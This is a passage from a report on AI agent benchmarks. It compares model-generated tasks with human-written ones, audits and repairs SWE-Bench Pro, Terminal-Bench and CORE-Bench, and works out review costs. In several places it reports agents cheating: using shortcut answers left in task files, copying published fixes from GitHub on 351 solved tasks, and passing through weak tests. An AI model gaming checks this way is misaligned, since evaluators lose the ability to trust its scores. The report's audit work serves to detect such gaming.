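No agent reached 0.20, mainly because of difficulty. Most tasks in the difficulty range were valid and had good coverage, except those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which hit the range most often but had a serious defect in seven of its 12 tasks there. The easiest way to match a pass rate is to stay close to the original, which risks producing a copy.

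In one successful case, the original task was to find an angry customer's email and post a summary, and the target model passed it in all six attempts. Kimi K3 turned it into a handover between engineers, in which the agent has to read overnight alerts and list the critical incidents still open at 7 a.m. A later email may have closed an incident that an earlier one reported. The target model passed this version in two of six attempts.

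The builders read the agents' working sessions and found the same mistakes in all five. An agent would add a subtle condition to make a task harder, then spell it out in the instruction to be fair, which made the task easy again. Agents also tested a draft once, changed it heavily in response, and submitted the new version untested.

Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when it had 180 minutes instead of 45. The longer sessions also used the model's highest reasoning setting, so the extra time may not explain the whole gain. Time is still a plausible cause, because an agent can only learn a draft's pass rate by running the target model on it, which takes time. Kimi K3 spent 3.4 times as much per session and produced about three times as many usable tasks, so the cost per task hardly changed ($12.62 compared with $11.88). These figures cover only the authoring agent's own use and exclude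 the target model's runs.

Even six attempts give only a rough estimate of a task's difficulty. If the target model passes a task half the time, the measured pass rate will still fall outside the range about one time in eight.

AutoDataBench scores training tasks, which have to suit one model at its current level. It gives 0 to a sound task that DeepSeek-V4-Pro never passes, though that task could be one of the best in a benchmark. The scores therefore probably understate how well these agents would write benchmark tasks. Coverage also matters less for a benchmark, since one built around a single model's habits would be unfair to that model.

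Difficulty is hard to predict for benchmark tasks, as it is for training tasks. Builders who want tasks of medium difficulty, which Ndzomga recommends for ranking agents with few tasks, will have to pay to run agents on every draft. Invalid verifiers and near-copies are also at least as harmful in a benchmark as in training.

### Easier in one comparison, harder in another

Two projects compared generated tasks with human-curated ones in the same field and got opposite results.

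*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Q-DevBench, in which agents operate simulated laboratory instruments that replay data from real physics experiments. Physicists contributed 37 tasks, such as sweeping a current at several temperatures and working out where a material becomes superconducting. To scale up, people chose published papers with their datasets, and a series of models picked a question, selected one slice of the data that could answer it, and wrote the task and its marking scheme. An expert reviewed the results, and 47 tasks went into the comparison.

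A model graded every attempt from 0 to 4. Nine agent configurations averaged 1.88 on the expert tasks and 3.07 on the semi-synthetic ones. Cai and colleagues suggest that the generated tasks had a narrower scope and required fewer judgments in sequence. This fits the method, because tying each question to one slice of data makes it answerable but also limits its scope. The gap may also exist because the experts' tasks included private measurements, while models may have read the papers behind the generated ones. The two sets also have different marking schemes, so their scores may not be comparable.

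*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) generated 50 data-analysis tasks in each of three scientific fields, once with Claude Opus 4.8 and once with GPT-5.6 Sol. The generator plans a task, creates the data and calculates an answer. The same model then attempts the task three times. If it succeeds even once, the system revises the task, for up to ten rounds. In one example, the first version asked how many different molecular barcodes appeared in some DNA data, which an agent could simply count. The revised data contained reading errors, as real sequencing data does, so one molecule could appear under several slightly different barcodes. All three attempts counted each variant as a separate molecule.

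The table shows the average accuracy of ten models.

| Field | Human-curated tasks | Tasks by Opus 4.8 | Tasks by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational biology | 79.8% | 57.4% | 74.1% |
| Materials science | 95.7% | 70.2% | 77.6% |

Kim and colleagues emphasise drops of 22.4 and 25.5 points, which are for tasks that Opus 4.8 wrote. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks, the drops were 5.7 and 18.1 points. There is no such comparison for the third field, clinical imaging, because its human-curated tasks are marked differently.

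The two projects' results conflict less than they seem to. Most AutoSciBench tasks were easy in the first round, like those in Q-DevBench, and became harder only because the system kept revising any task that its solver could pass. TASTE's scores also fell after a similar rewriting stage. Models seem to write easy tasks by default, but they can write hard ones if a system repeatedly returns the easy ones for revision. This process takes many trial runs. An AutoSciBench question cost between $22 and $114, depending on the field and the generator, and most of the money was spent on building and solving the tasks.

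### Could defects explain the lower scores?

A system that searches for tasks its solver always fails will also find tasks with wrong reference answers. AutoSciBench uses a judge to catch ambiguous tasks, but the same model generates, solves and judges the tasks, so it may well repeat a misreading at each stage.

One generated task gives the agent simulated DNA data for 45 markers and asks how many show a particular kind of instability caused by a tumour. The generator made some markers unstable and gave others misleading patterns, such as signs of contamination. The answer is a single number, so if the data for even one marker fitted two explanations equally well, a careful analyst could get the whole task wrong.

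The best agents' scores give a rough upper limit on how common such defects are. On the biology tasks that Opus 4.8 wrote, GPT-6 Astra scored 81 percent. If it never reproduced a wrong stored answer, no more than 19 percent of the stored answers can be wrong. If 19 percent were wrong and the sound tasks were exactly as hard as the human-curated ones, the average would have fallen from 79.8 to about 65 percent, which accounts for about 15 of the 22.4 points that Kim and colleagues measured. In materials science, where the best agent scored 90 percent, the same reasoning accounts for about 10 of the 25.5 points. The limit would be looser if the best agent shared some of the generator's mistakes, since other agents would then be marked wrong for correct answers. Defects could explain a good part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

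The researchers also had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol rate every task from 1 to 5 for verifiability, meaning whether it has one clear, checkable answer. The generated biology tasks got higher ratings than the human-curated ones. In materials science, which also had the biggest drop in agents' scores, the generated tasks got lower ratings (3.49 and 3.93 for the two generators, compared with 4.76). Both raters had written some of the tasks. Opus 4.8 gave its own materials tasks 3.80, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave them 3.18, although Opus 4.8 had rated the human-curated set more strictly. Having experts work through a sample of the tasks that every agent failed would be a much better test of the generated answers.

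### Do generated tasks rank models in the same order?

A difference in difficulty does not have to change the ranking. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a benchmark that draws some tasks from real-world records and adapts others from existing benchmarks. The adapted tasks were 10.4 points harder on average, but scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.99 across 24 entries. This compares two sources of material, so it doesn't show that scores on synthetic tasks would agree as well with scores on tasks written by people.

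In Q-DevBench, the four Claude models ranked in the same order on the expert and semi-synthetic tasks, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. But five of the nine configurations were from OpenAI, and on the expert tasks only the highest- and lowest-ranked configurations had scores far enough apart to distinguish from chance.

In the AutoSciBench results for computational biology, the ranking of ten models on the human-curated tasks has a correlation of about 0.76 with their ranking on either generated set. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 came first and second on all three sets, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last. Rankings in between varied more. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, was eighth on the human-curated tasks, fifth on those generated by Opus 4.8 and fourth on those generated by GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer choosing between two mid-ranking models could easily pick a different one depending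 on the set.

The two generated sets agreed more closely with each other (0.93) than either did with the human-curated set. This could mean that generated tasks measure something slightly different from human-curated ones. A more mundane explanation is that Kim and colleagues ran the generated tasks themselves but took the human-curated scores from a public leaderboard, where some models had used different reasoning settings. In materials science, all the models scored between 92.7 and 97.7 percent on the human-curated tasks, so their ranking there means very little.

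Human-curated benchmarks can also rank models poorly. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that agent benchmarks differ sharply in how much information they give about the order of models, and that adding tasks doesn't always make a leaderboard reliable. If a generated set ranks models differently from a human-curated one, the human-curated ranking may be the wrong one.

Two further comparisons do not involve agents. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) studied systems that look up documents and answer questions from them. They had GPT-4o write 100 questions and answers for each of four document collections, then compared the results with those from about 100 human questions per collection. When the systems differed only in how they retrieved documents, the human and synthetic questions mostly produced similar rankings, with an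 average correlation of 0.84 on the best measure. When the systems used different language models, the rankings were often very different, and some were reversed. Each ranking included only four or five systems, so swapping two of them changes the correlation a lot. The synthetic questions were also easier, and the researchers deliberately did not check their quality.

For *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) had models write 62,899 documents for tests of library cataloguing, such as assigning a text to a subject. He then checked the subject tests against real catalogue records and passages from published books. Methods ranked in a similar order on the synthetic and natural texts, but their scores differed between the two. This is more encouraging for rankings, though sorting documents is very different from using tools over many turns.

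### Do generated tasks favour the generator's own family?

The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from language tasks. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models write test texts for machine translation and grade the translations. Each model ranked itself first, even though the other models agreed on a different order. Part of the bias came from the grading and part from the texts, which reflected the model's own style even when the researchers asked for variety. Making the texts more diverse reduced the bias but did not remove it, and a test on open-ended chat gave similar results. *Silencer* (2025), which also studied model-written benchmarks outside agent work, reports that the bias can run the other way, with some models' scores on them being too low.

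Agent benchmarks should be less exposed to biased grading if code checks the final state of a database or file, because style doesn't affect the result. The choice of tasks can still help one model family, since a model may write instructions that related models can interpret easily, or build tasks around methods that they tend to use.

In AutoSciBench, each generator ranked lower on its own tasks than on the other's. Averaged over the three fields, Opus 4.8 ranked seventh of ten models on its own tasks and fourth on GPT-5.6 Sol's, while GPT-5.6 Sol ranked sixth on its own and third on Opus 4.8's. This is expected, because each generator kept revising its tasks until it failed them. TASTE's tasks, which Gemini models wrote and made harder, also lowered the scores of Gemini agents more than those of most other agents.

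Other models from the generators' families may still have benefited. Excluding the two generators, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, leaves four Claude and four GPT models. On average, these GPT models scored 7 points higher than the Claude models on the tasks Opus 4.8 wrote and 16 points higher on those GPT-5.6 Sol wrote. That 9-point difference falls to about 6 without Claude Haiku 4.5, which did very badly on GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks. This is only weak evidence, because there are few models and only one generator per family.

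Selecting tasks by whether a particular solver passes them can bias a benchmark. Keeping only tasks that the solver passed removes some of its failures and raises its score relative to other models, while keeping only tasks that it failed puts it at a disadvantage. Builders can avoid the most direct form of this bias by leaving the solver out of the published ranking, although closely related models may share some of its strengths and weaknesses.

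Using several generators makes the bias measurable. For part of his dataset, Bommarito gave 15 models the same written specifications and recorded which model wrote each document, so anyone can compare scores by the model that wrote it. Builders of agent tasks could do the same to check whether each model family ranks higher on tasks its own models wrote.

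## Auditing and repairing a finished benchmark

Some defects survive the checks made before release, and others arise afterward. Before Terminal-Bench 2.0 came out, people and language models reviewed its tasks, and testers tried to pass them by cheating. Within months of release, it had more than 50 open defect reports from users. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1, using these reports and the records of agents' attempts at the tasks. In 12 of the 28, a software package, web page or other dependency had changed since release.

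### Why strong agents expose defects

Suppose an agent truly succeeds in a share *a* of its attempts, and the verifier rejects a share *r* of the correct attempts and accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones. The agent's observed score is then

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

On a benchmark with *r* = 0.1 and *f* = 0, an agent that truly succeeds half the time will score 45 percent. Of its 55 failures per 100 attempts, defects cause 5, or about 9 percent, and the rest are the agent's own mistakes. An agent that truly succeeds 95 percent of the time will score 85.5 percent, and defects cause 9.5 of its 14.5 failures, or about 66 percent. Reading the stronger agent's failures is therefore a more efficient way to find defects.

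False acceptances follow the opposite pattern. With *f* = 0.05 and *r* = 0, undeserved passes make up 31 percent of all passes for an agent that truly succeeds 10 percent of the time, but less than 1 percent for one that succeeds 95 percent of the time. This assumes the same *f* for both agents, but a stronger agent may be better at finding shortcuts.

Solving for *a* gives (*s* − *f*)/(1 − *r* − *f*), where *s* is the observed score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) attributes this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. With *r* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.05, an observed score of 80 percent corresponds to a true success rate of about 88 percent. If these error rates are the same for two agents, the measured gap between them is 15 percent smaller than the true gap. Builders seldom know *r* and *f* well enough to correct a score this way, so they have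 to find the defects instead.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found many errors in CORE-Bench Hard. In each of its 45 tasks, an agent receives the code and data from a published paper and must get the code running and report certain results. Early agents often got stuck on conflicting software versions before a wrong stored answer could affect them. Later, an agent came close to a perfect score once its developer had corrected a few grading errors by hand.

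The team then used language models to review the logs of the best agents. For each failed attempt, the models looked for signs that the agent had answered correctly. For each passing attempt, they checked whether the agent had reproduced the paper's results and done the right calculation. People read the logs of every failed task and every task the models flagged.

| Problem | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
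| Shortcut | 20 | The answer is already in a file supplied with the code |
| Grading error | 7 | The stored answer is the rounded value in a figure, and the agent reports the exact value from a text file |
| Unsolvable task | 4 | The link to the data no longer works |
| Unclear or faulty question | 3 | The question asks for accuracy on a test dataset without identifying it |
| Wrong stored answer | 1 | The question asks for the highest value, and the stored answer is the lowest |

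Four tasks had both an error and a shortcut, so the problems affected 31 of the 45 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 of these, edited the other 15, and added 10 new tasks to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks.

In one task from the same project, the correct answer changed from run to run. Three runs of the code had given the same result while the team was building the benchmark. The team became suspicious only when several agents failed without making any visible mistake, and two more runs confirmed the problem.

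### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI meant SWE-Bench Pro to avoid the weaknesses of earlier sets of harvested programming tasks. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, people built each environment, rewrote the original issue as a problem statement with a list of requirements, and checked that the tests were relevant and gave stable results. The public part has 731 tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, when its audit of SWE-bench Verified led it to drop that benchmark.

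The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent within eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of these tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

In one review, agents based on OpenAI's Codex investigated each task with access to its code and environment. They could run the tests and read nearby code, which often resolves an apparent ambiguity in the instruction. The agents investigated each task several times independently, and a researcher then read the summaries and made the final judgment. The review found that 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4 percent) were broken.

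In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They judged it from the instruction, tests and reference solution before looking at any automated analysis, and referred disagreements for further review. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent.

One of the broken tasks is to write a function that prints entries from a table of contents. The instruction specifies the spacing exactly, and its examples have one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests require two spaces, so an agent that follows the instruction fails.

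The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1 percent (about 30 tasks) in the agent-based review. The engineers also more often reported several problems in the same task. When the agent-based review assigned a defect category, the engineers' judgments overlapped with it 74 percent of the time.

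OpenAI regards the agent-based review as conservative and estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. But the engineers may have been too severe. They saw only flagged tasks, so the audit cannot be used to estimate how often they would call a sound task broken. "Not broken" was not their most common label for any of the 286 tasks, although they counted only 249 as broken. The other 37 presumably had problems they considered minor or could not agree on.

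OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers. It also said that agents now make such audits much easier, because they can inspect hundreds of tasks at a depth that used to be impractical.

### The repair that became SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues repaired the same 731 tasks in several rounds and described the result, SWE-Bench Pro V2, in October 2026. In an early round, an automated audit flagged 387 tasks. Engineers revised them and repeated the audit until about 700 of the 731 tasks passed. Two new audits then flagged 200 tasks, so passing the earlier audit had been weak evidence that a task was sound. (OpenAI's agent-based review also arrived at 200, but that seems to be a coincidence.)

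In the first new audit, a model compared each task's instruction, tests and reference solution without running anything. It looked for six patterns, such as a requirement that appears only in the tests, and a person reviewed the results. This audit flagged 161 tasks.

The second started from failures. Four combinations of model and agent program attempted every task, and a model judged whether the agent or the task was to blame for each failed run. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the comparison of texts had missed. One involves a program that lists the applications on a Mac. If it cannot read an application's name, it should use the name of the application's folder. Two combinations therefore reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the developers' code removes ".app", which the instruction did not mention.

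Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task, deciding whether each flag was justified. They had to cite the file and line that supported each decision. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, and 26 of the rejected flags had claimed that the instruction gave away the solution.

When repairing tasks, the engineers required each instruction to state every behaviour that the hidden tests check, but not how the developers implemented it. They could add a missing requirement to an instruction, but they never altered a test to fit an instruction or rewrote an instruction to match a wrong test. If the tests were at fault, the engineers normally removed the task.

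A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes a task that shows why the rule is needed. The agent has to write an operator that checks that a value is *not* in a list. Given the value 3 and a list of 5, 3.14159 and 4, the operator should return "true", but the test only accepts "false". The original developers made this mistake and later fixed it, but the benchmark uses their first version. Changing the instructions to ask for the wrong result would make the task passable, but a pass would no longer be evidence of good programming.

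After the engineers finished with the flags, a final review covered the whole set. The table shows what happened to the 480 tasks the project repaired or removed.

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instruction left out | 119 | 22 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
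| The grading files or environment are faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The total is 66 percent of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate of 30 percent. Much of the difference comes from what the two teams counted. Nearly half of the 480 tasks needed changes only to their grading files, such as a script that ran every test in a project when only a few were needed. The first four rows are closer to OpenAI's definition of a broken task and total 212 tasks, or 29 percent. This agreement is encouraging, but the two teams may not have identified the same tasks.

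Removing tasks with weak tests was the simplest policy, but it discarded some that could have been repaired. In one of the 33, the agent has to build a cache, which stores results for later use, but the tests check only how it handles errors, so a cache that never stores or returns anything would pass. An engineer could have added a test for storage and retrieval and kept the task, as the team did in one other case. But a new test can be too narrow and reject correct solutions, so someone would have had to check it against several of them.

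### Checking a repair with people or models

A repaired instruction can still leave out necessary information, and the person who repaired it will find the gap hard to notice because they have read the tests and the reference solution. Dan and colleagues therefore used blind re-implementation, in which a second engineer wrote a solution from the new instruction alone. The team kept the new instruction only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

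A successful blind re-implementation is good evidence that the instruction contains enough information for a competent programmer to pass, but weaker evidence that the instruction has only one reading. If an instruction has two equally natural readings and the tests accept only one, then half the time a single engineer will choose the right one and the repair will be accepted. Three engineers would all choose it only one time in eight. Blind re-implementation also cannot reveal weak tests, because it tries only a serious attempt at the task, or an instruction that gives away the solution, because the engineer would pass easily.

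SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which Zheng, Shang and colleagues published in September 2026, tests its repairs with trial runs by models. Dan and colleagues say it refines 102 tasks that came up in public reports and outside audits, including OpenAI's. Their own audit covered every task, whether or not anyone had complained about it.

Trial runs by models are cheaper than an engineer's time, so a team can run many of them. But models tend to make the same errors, so ten runs may give little more information than one. A model that remembers the published fix may also pass when the instruction is still incomplete, and the team would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked. A contracted engineer probably hasn't seen the fix, so for repairs that supply missing requirements, one blind human solution is better evidence than one successful model run. Using both would be better still, because a model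 run can cheaply expose problems with the environment.

Repairs to grading code can also introduce new errors. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), which covers language benchmarks, describes a new scoring program that compared the probabilities a model assigned to two possible answers. The program had access only to the model's 50 most likely words. On most questions neither answer was among them, so the program defaulted to the more common answer, and changes to a question's wording appeared to have no effect on the model. The researchers noticed the error only when they looked at the underlying probabilities. They now require every scoring fix to come with a test that fails if the bug is still present.

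Dan and colleagues repeated two basic checks on the finished set. On all 642 remaining tasks, the reference solution passes and an empty attempt fails. They also grade every attempt in a clean copy of the environment, so nothing an agent changed outside its submitted code can affect the result.

### What audits miss

Most audits use an automated filter to choose which tasks people examine. Any defect the filter misses remains in the benchmark and is not counted in the estimated defect rate.

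Buchanan and colleagues measured this on 34 random tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. Their filter flagged 14 tasks, and people confirmed that 12 were defective. The team also reviewed the 20 unflagged tasks and found three more defective ones: one had a wrong reference answer, one had a grader that gave varying verdicts, and one had an instruction with two plausible answers. Reviewing only the flagged tasks would have put the defect rate at 35 percent, while the full review put it at 44 percent. People also found two bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 tasks. Some of these tasks had already been flagged for other reasons, so fixing only the flagged problem would have left some of them broken.

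If OpenAI's filter also found only 12 of every 15 defective tasks, SWE-Bench Pro would have about 311 broken tasks, or 43 percent. Fifteen tasks are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the audit offers no better one because OpenAI's engineers reviewed none of the 445 unflagged tasks. Dan and colleagues' final review also suggests that flagging misses defects. It found 94 more instructions with missing requirements, beyond the 25 that engineers had already repaired in response to flags.

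The solution is to review a random sample of the unflagged tasks as well. If people checked 100 of the 445 and found five broken, the best estimate would be about 22 broken tasks among the 445, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 50. Measuring what share of defects the filter catches takes more work. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that estimating this share to within 8.5 percentage points for an automated scanner requires about 100 known defects, if the true share is about 85 percent. Few benchmarks have 100 known defects of one kind.

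Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, began by checking a random sample of 200 tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which models translate questions into database queries. They found that 34 percent of the stored queries were wrong (plus or minus about 6.6 points). BIRD's team had experts correct the benchmark in November 2025, using user feedback from the previous year, but 47 of the 68 errors in the sample remained. Reported error rates for BIRD range from 7 to over 50 percent, partly because auditors disagree about what counts as an error, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

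An audit of failed runs cannot find false acceptances, because those runs passed, so it would have missed the cache that stores nothing. This gap is serious because Zhang and colleagues found that official verifiers are more often too lenient than too strict. Nadgir and colleagues found 20 tasks with shortcuts because they also examined passing runs. They still had to tell the models what to look for, and they acknowledge that some problems appear only in particular runs. In a companion set of tasks from other fields, they had to remove another five tasks after reading the logs of 12 more agents.

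VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, which has its own coding benchmark, found that SWE-Bench Pro's verifiers gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts it reviewed. OpenAI's figure is close to this, but OpenAI counted tasks, and a broken task can still give the right verdict on many attempts.

Re-running the reference solution is the most dependable way to find tasks that have broken since release. When Buchanan and colleagues had several inexpensive models classify the defects in Terminal-Bench, the models agreed poorly on which tasks had been affected by outside changes (a kappa of 0.21 to 0.41). If a solution that used to work now fails, the task has been affected, but re-running the reference solution misses changes that affect only other solutions.

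Removing defective tasks can change what a benchmark measures. From CORE-Bench Hard to v1.1, the share of computer science fell from 40 to 33 percent, while that of medical science rose from 29 to 41 percent. An agent that is better at medical code could therefore gain on its rivals without improving. Audits that start from agents' failures also examine mostly hard tasks, so removing every doubtful one makes the benchmark easier. Adding details to instructions can also make it easier. Part of a programmer's job is working out unstated conventions from nearby code, and a task no longer tests that skill once a repair states the convention.

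### How scores change after a repair

Repairing false rejections adds *a* × *r* to an agent's score, so strong agents gain the most. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions of Terminal-Bench and found roughly this pattern, with scores changing by up to 12 points. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most relative to the overall trend and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents scored slightly lower than before. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents rarely solved them even after repair, and some repairs made the tests stricter.

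Five of the 28 tasks account for about 63 percent of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Agents passed each of these five at most 15 percent of the time before the repair and more than half the time afterwards. The overall order of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Either version can therefore be used to find roughly the best agents, but comparisons between agents with neighbouring ranks depend on the version used.

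A stable average can also hide changes for individual models. *CodeAssay* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, graded the same programs before and after an audit. The share that passed rose only from 91.0 to 91.2 percent, but the effect differed between models.

The changes in SWE-Bench Pro were much larger. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* lists the scores that developers reported for their models on the original version, and Dan and colleagues' results include four of those models.

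| Model | Original version | V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.4% | 92.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 64.8% | 87.2% |

Dan and colleagues used different agent programs and settings from the developers, so the repair may not explain the whole difference, but it plausibly explains most of it. If 30 percent of the original tasks rejected every correct attempt, an agent with a true success rate of 92 percent would have scored about 64 percent. All four models had nearly the same score on the original version but differ by up to eight points on V2, as expected if the defects had obscured real differences.

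This simple account cannot be entirely right, because the best agents scored over 80 percent on the original version. If 249 of the 731 tasks were broken, 482 were sound. A score of 80.3 percent means 587 passes, so at least 105 of them were on broken tasks. Some broken tasks had weak tests, and on others an agent may have guessed the unstated detail or already known the published fix.

Agents could also look up the fix. During the repair, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it still solved only 237 of them when it could no longer reach GitHub. In the tests for SWE-Bench Pro Verified, blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. V2 therefore combines repairs that raise scores with access rules that lower them, so the difference in scores between versions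 shows only the net effect.

On V2, Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4 percent of the tasks and fails four. At least one of the systems tested passed each task, which is strong evidence that every task is possible. This doesn't rule out false acceptances, and the rules cannot stop a model from reproducing a fix from its training data. The repair also showed that leading agents had little room to improve on these tasks. Dan and colleagues selected 51 hard tasks to separate weaker systems. Scores on these tasks range from 52.9 to 98.0 percent, but they do not separate the top four systems.

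Scores from different versions still circulate under the same name. In October 2026, Scale Labs was still ranking models on the original 731 tasks, with a top score of 61.5 percent. Someone who compared that with the 99.4 percent on V2 might think models had improved enormously within weeks. SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem, because some of its tasks would not run on every developer's machines. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, while later Anthropic models were tested on all 500. An agent that passes 382 of 477 tasks scores 80 percent, but its score on the full set could be from 76.4 to 81 percent, depending on how it did on the 23 missing tasks.

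Time limits need the same care. More than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because the agent ran out of time. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with the agent program Codex than with Terminus-2, but most of the gap disappeared when both had up to 32 times as long. The repair only ensures that the reference solution and the verifier can finish with time to spare. Whether a slow but correct agent should fail depends on what the benchmark is for, so anyone who publishes a score should also state the time limit.

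Buchanan and colleagues recommend giving each release a number, a digital fingerprint of every task and a public list of changes. Dan and colleagues also publish the grade for every attempt at every task. With task-level grades from both versions, a developer can compare an old agent with a new one on only the tasks that did not change. In SWE-Bench Pro, 251 tasks kept their own files unchanged, but the shared grading code changed for all of them, so the old attempts would have to be graded again.

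## Dividing the work between people and models

Engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, while a model can write a new task for a few dollars. People's time is therefore the scarce resource, and builders have to decide which steps to spend it on.

### What an admitted task costs

Published costs for generated tasks are hard to compare, because some figures cover every candidate and others cover only tasks that passed all the checks. Budgeting requires the cost per admitted task, including the money spent on candidates that failed.

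*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that puts several agents in a simulated house, gives each one different private information and limits how many messages they can send. A model writes each task, a program checks the goal, and two other models score the task on eight criteria. Agents must then complete the task with all the private information revealed, which proves that it is physically possible. Generating a task cost $0.74, but only about one in 13 was admitted to the benchmark, so each admitted task cost $9.70.

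| Source | Reported cost | Cost per admitted task |
|---|---|---|
| Juneja and colleagues, EnactToM | $0.74 per generated task | $9.70 |
| Keren and colleagues, TASTE | $2.50 per task, plus $10 per domain | $2.61 |
| Lv and colleagues, SCALECUA | $0.93 to $1.01 per accepted task | Up to about $8 |
| Xie and colleagues, AgentSynth | $0.60 per chain of small tasks | About $1.15 per chain |

The TASTE figure is the total cost of $725 divided by 278 tasks. SCALECUA accepted more than 24,000 tasks at about a dollar each, but fewer than 3,000 reached its final training set, which raises the cost to about $8 per task used. Some of the excluded tasks may have been sound but too easy or too hard for training, and a benchmark could keep those.

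Xie and colleagues estimate the cost of an AgentSynth chain by multiplying the price of one step by 50, the typical number of steps. This seems to leave out failed chains. In one experiment, the system completed 52 percent of its longest chains, so the real cost per completed chain is probably about twice as high. They also get six tasks from each chain by summarising its first step, its first two steps and so on, which gives their quoted cost of $0.10 per task. But the six tasks overlap heavily, so they provide much less information than six separate ones.

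Much of the variation in cost comes from how strict the gates are. Juneja and colleagues' rule of thumb is $1 to $10 per task, depending on strictness. The agents in AutoDataBench cost $4.81 to $27.69 per usable task, excluding trial runs.

These figures exclude the cost of building the environment. TASTE reused the databases, tools and policies of τ²-bench, and it learned from example tasks that people had already corrected. SCALECUA and AgentSynth ran on OSWorld's virtual desktop, and EnactToM used an existing house simulator. The figures also exclude human review. Juneja and colleagues rated 50 tasks by hand to set the pass marks for their judging models, then checked another 50 to see whether each task required the intended reasoning about what other agents know. Two hours of review at $50 an hour would add $100 to a task, ten times the highest figure in the table.

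### Three budgets for 500 tasks

The budgets below assume a wage of $50 an hour, model fees of $9.70 per task and an environment that already exists. The range of 4.4 to 17.1 hours per task for writing by hand comes from Xie and colleagues' figures for OSWorld and TheAgentCompany. Correcting their count of OSWorld's tasks raises the lower total to about 2,440 hours. The two hours for review are roughly what engineers needed for each flagged task in SWE-Bench Pro.

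| Plan | Human hours | Labour | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all 500 by hand | 2,200–8,550 | $110,000–$427,500 | Small |
| Generate 500 and review each | 1,000 | $50,000 | $4,850 |
| Generate 500 and review a random 100 | 200 | $10,000 | $4,850 |

Reviewing every task takes longer than the table shows, because people have to replace the tasks they reject. If they reject 10 percent, they must review about 556 candidates to end up with 500 tasks, which takes 1,110 hours. If they reject 30 percent, it takes about 1,430 hours. Writing tasks by hand, at 4.4 hours each, is faster only if reviewers reject more than about 55 percent of candidates.

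The price of generating tasks hardly matters in the second plan. Cutting it from $10 to $1 per task would save $4,500 out of about $55,000, and if the cheaper tasks had more defects, the extra review would soon use up the saving. The price of the environment matters more, because a single website replica, at the $20,000 that Barber and Denain cite, costs more than everything else in the third plan.

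### What a random sample of 100 can establish

Suppose people review 100 randomly chosen tasks and find ten defective. The best estimate of the defect rate is 10 percent. The Wilson formula gives a 95 percent interval around it:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 100, this is (0.1192 ± 0.0619)/1.0384, or from 5.5 to 17.4 percent. Among the 400 tasks that nobody reviewed, about 22 to 70 are therefore likely to be defective.

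The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for defects that reviewers miss. In SWE-bench Verified, 82 defective tasks each got past three reviewers. If reviewers catch two out of three defects and find ten, the sample probably contained 15.

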